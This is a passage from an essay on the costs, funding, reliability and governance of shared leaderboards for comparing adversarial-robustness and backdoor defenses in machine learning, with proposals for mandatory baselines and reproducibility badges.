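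The amount of computation that training requires also affects what a record should store. *Robustness Evaluation and Adversarial Training of an Instance Segmentation Model* (2022) reports that training and validating models that outline objects in pictures took 7,037 GPU-hours and, by an online calculator's estimate, emitted about 1,050 kilograms of carbon dioxide. Testing the best models took 102 hours and emitted about 13 kilograms. For defenses that work by training, sharing the finished models, as RobustBench does, therefore avoids far more computation and emissions than sharing their scores.

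### Researchers' time and access to computing

Labor costs much more than electricity. Suppose a researcher needs three days to install a rival's code, adapt it and fix what breaks. In the example with 50 papers and five baselines each, that makes 250 installations and 750 working days a year. With a shared record, the organizers would install each of the 50 new defenses once, which would take 150 days and save 600, or between two and three years of one person's work. Three days is a guess, but labor also appears to have cost much more than electricity in the reproducibility study of 744 security papers. Its checks took more than eight person-years and 10,000 hours of computing, and at 300 watts the electricity would have cost less than $600.

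AI agents can now do part of this work, so a shared record will probably save less labor. The record would also be cheaper to run, since its organizers could use the same agents.

A shared record might also provide better baselines than most teams can produce themselves. Debenedetti and colleagues tried to repeat a published defense with a reported robust accuracy of 63.58%. They studied the released code and checked their own settings, but still reached only 59.92%. If they had been introducing a rival method, using that figure as the baseline would have made their method look almost four points better.

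The same thing seems to happen often in machine learning on networks of linked items, such as web pages. *A Living Leaderboard for Graph Machine Learning* (2026) automatically collects published results and looks for the best known score of each method. One of the simplest baselines is a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a plain neural network. In 57.3% of the papers that report results on the Cornell dataset, the best known MLP score beats every other kind of method in the paper. This is not necessarily evidence of cheating, since some of the better scores may have appeared after those papers.

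Unequal access to computing is another strong argument for a shared record. Among other projects on robust models, *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) logged 322.5 GPU-hours, and *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) used about 800. A laboratory with a single GPU would need two weeks for the first, about five for the second, and almost six months to repeat the successful runs of Abad and colleagues.

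Computing power may also affect who gets published. In 2026, CVPR, a leading computer-vision conference, required authors to fill in a form about their computing but did not show reviewers the answers. mlhonk, who attended, reports in the blog post *61. CVPR 2026 Recap* that acceptance correlated strongly with the number of GPUs. The post suggests that teams with more GPUs can run more experiments and so are more likely to find something that works. Such teams may also have more experienced researchers, so the correlation does not show that computing itself gets papers accepted. A shared record would help smaller teams with the baselines, but they would still have to pay to develop their own method.

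### Who pays for upkeep

A shared record saves many teams work, but one team has to pay for it. In the example, each team avoids 500 runs, or about 730 GPU-hours, and 15 days of work. If the record holds 250 defenses and its organizers check every new result and add two attacks a year, they would need 15,000 runs a year, or about 22,000 GPU-hours. At an assumed rental price of $2 per GPU-hour, that is $44,000 a year, plus the salary of at least one engineer. No single team would save enough to cover this.

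Companies have sometimes paid for such services and then stopped. Papers with Code, launched in 2018, linked machine-learning papers to their code and listed the best results on thousands of tasks. It joined Facebook's AI division in 2019 with a promise to remain a "neutral, open and free resource". Facebook's parent company, now called Meta, shut it down on July 24 or 25, 2025, according to *Papers with Code · Shutdown record*, a page on CodeSOTA, a site intended to replace Papers with Code.

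López-Moreno, Kim and Dolores-Cuenca (2026) report in *Standardization of Post-Publication Code Verification is Possible* that, since the closure, nobody can fully recover the old result tables or the links between papers and independent versions of their code, many of which outsiders had contributed. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, announced that it would continue the service, but it accepts results only for models that are public on its own site and work with its testing software. Niels, an engineer there, has since worked on a revival in which AI agents read papers and build the leaderboards. He wrote in an online discussion that he was checking the results himself for now.

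A company can also change a measuring tool while it is still running. Perspective API, a free Google service that scores how toxic a text is, will shut down on December 31, 2026. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) found 241 papers that use or study it. Google had retrained the underlying model without numbering each version. When other researchers rescored the same prompts with a later version, the number labeled toxic fell by 49%, and the ranking of 37 language models changed.

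Leaderboards that rely on public money or volunteers are also hard to sustain. The US government's TrojAI leaderboard ended with the program that paid for it and attracted few outside teams. RobustBench depends on researchers who have other work, and its list of CIFAR-10 defenses is out of date. Hartmann and colleagues recommend spreading the funding over several institutions, so that losing one would slow the work but not end it. They point to Dynabench, a testing platform that Meta handed to the nonprofit consortium MLCommons in 2022. They don't estimate the cost, and they admit that nobody has found a lasting way to fund such tools, because research grants usually end long before the tools stop needing maintenance.

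### Errors, tampering and old tests

Organizers who collect results from published papers avoid most of the computing but have to decide which results are comparable. *A Living Leaderboard for Graph Machine Learning* uses automatic rules, a search for outliers and manual exclusions, but may still combine results from different evaluation protocols. Even people find it hard to tell whether two results are comparable. The leaderboard's software also needs the source files that authors post on the preprint server arXiv, and only about 80% of recent papers from three leading conferences are available there.

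Organizers who run the tests themselves can make mistakes that affect every entry. *Mizan* (2026), a leaderboard for language models in Iraqi Arabic, requires a person to approve each result before publication, but two faulty results were still published. One model scored worse than random guessing on one half of the test and normally on the other, which pointed to a technical failure. The organizers publicly withdrew both results, kept them on file and tested the models again. After improving the testing software, they re-ran the whole leaderboard.

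Re-running the whole record is the right way to handle an error, but in the backdoor example, with 250 defenses in 100 settings, it would take 25,000 runs, the same number the record saves in a year. The organizers could reduce the risk of re-running everything unnecessarily by first repeating a small sample to see whether the error changed any results.

López-Moreno and colleagues expect that people will cheat by inventing results or setting up "verification mills" if checking other people's work helps their careers. They would investigate anyone who had vouched for results that nobody could later reproduce. A record could also require contributors to submit more than scores, such as trained models or altered images that the organizers can test with little effort.

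Retiring old tests takes judgment as well as work. The graph-learning study found that researchers were increasingly using some old datasets despite known problems, perhaps because everyone else reports results on them. A shared record could strengthen this habit. Its organizers could stop requiring an attack once almost every serious defense stops it, while keeping the old results available. But they should still run the attack occasionally, since Abad and colleagues found that a defense can withstand difficult attacks yet fail against BadNets.

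The organizers can test new attacks only on defenses whose code they have, so a defense without code would keep its old scores. Authors have begun to share less code. *Position* (2026) examined papers from five leading conferences in machine learning and computer vision between 2021 and 2025. The share with public code had grown for years but fell markedly at all five in 2025, while the share with trained models fell less. Backdoor defenses may be an exception, since about 80% of the papers that Abad and colleagues surveyed provide code.

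### Requiring every paper to report the baselines

In an appendix, Abad and colleagues propose a public list of baseline results that every paper "must" report. They do not say there who would choose the baselines, who would enforce the rule or what would happen to a paper that ignored it.

The rule would make it harder for authors to choose weak competitors and would spare them reviewers' requests for one more baseline. Most teams would also need little computing time to follow it. Testing a new defense in 100 settings would take about six days on one GPU at the average speed of Abad and colleagues' runs, though ImageNet-1K would take longer. Repeating every test five times would take a month.

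A single list could not cover every defense, because speech recognition, federated learning and detectors each need their own tests. Without an exemption, reviewers might reject unusual work for not fitting the list. The organizers would also have considerable influence, since every paper would cite the methods they picked. They could limit this by publishing their criteria in advance and replacing part of the list each year.

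In the same appendix, Abad and colleagues advise authors who tune a new defense to spend equal effort on tuning its rivals. A shared record makes this difficult because stored results can't be tuned. If the record contained only results for default settings, a carefully tuned new defense would beat the stored ones too easily. The record would need results for a fixed number of settings per defense, and authors would have to keep to the same number. Trying ten settings would multiply the computing by ten for both stored and new defenses.

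A milder rule might work better at first. Authors would report each listed baseline or explain in a sentence why it does not apply. Reviewers would accept a cited result from the record as equal to a new run, and would ask for more only if the paper used a different protocol. Unless reviewers did this, cautious authors would keep re-running everything.

Conferences would have to make the rule official, because a team that follows it alone gains little. Conferences have changed authors' habits before. López-Moreno and colleagues note that many more papers came with code after NeurIPS encouraged it in 2019. Under the NeurIPS checklist printed in *Leaderboard Hacking* (2026), authors should provide scripts for the baselines as well as the new method, but reviewers generally still cannot reject a paper just because it lacks code.

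López-Moreno and colleagues would also reward outsiders for checking published work. Anyone could send a journal or conference publisher a report on a paper's results, and reviewers would assess the evidence. The paper could earn one badge for results repeated with the original code and another for results obtained with newly written code. Only the first successful report of each kind would count, which should encourage people to check less famous papers. Reviewers would also assess reports of failed attempts, and the original authors could reply. The proposal adds work for editors, so its designers suggest a trial with five to ten papers over six months.

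The 2026 NeurIPS conference already has an experimental official track for studies that repeat earlier research, according to its *Call for Reproducibility Papers*. NeurIPS's *MLRC 2026* describes the track as the latest of several steps to make such work more rewarding, after years of workshops and a separate conference in 2025. López-Moreno and colleagues welcome the track but point out that a conference can accept only a limited number of these studies, and that readers of the original paper may never find them.

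Funders could pay for maintenance over five or ten years and require the organizers to name a successor in advance. Hartmann and colleagues think money alone would not be enough, because universities treat this work as service and give it little credit in hiring and promotion. An early-career researcher who spends two years keeping a leaderboard accurate may save colleagues hundreds of days of work but publish fewer papers than someone who spent those years proposing new defenses.
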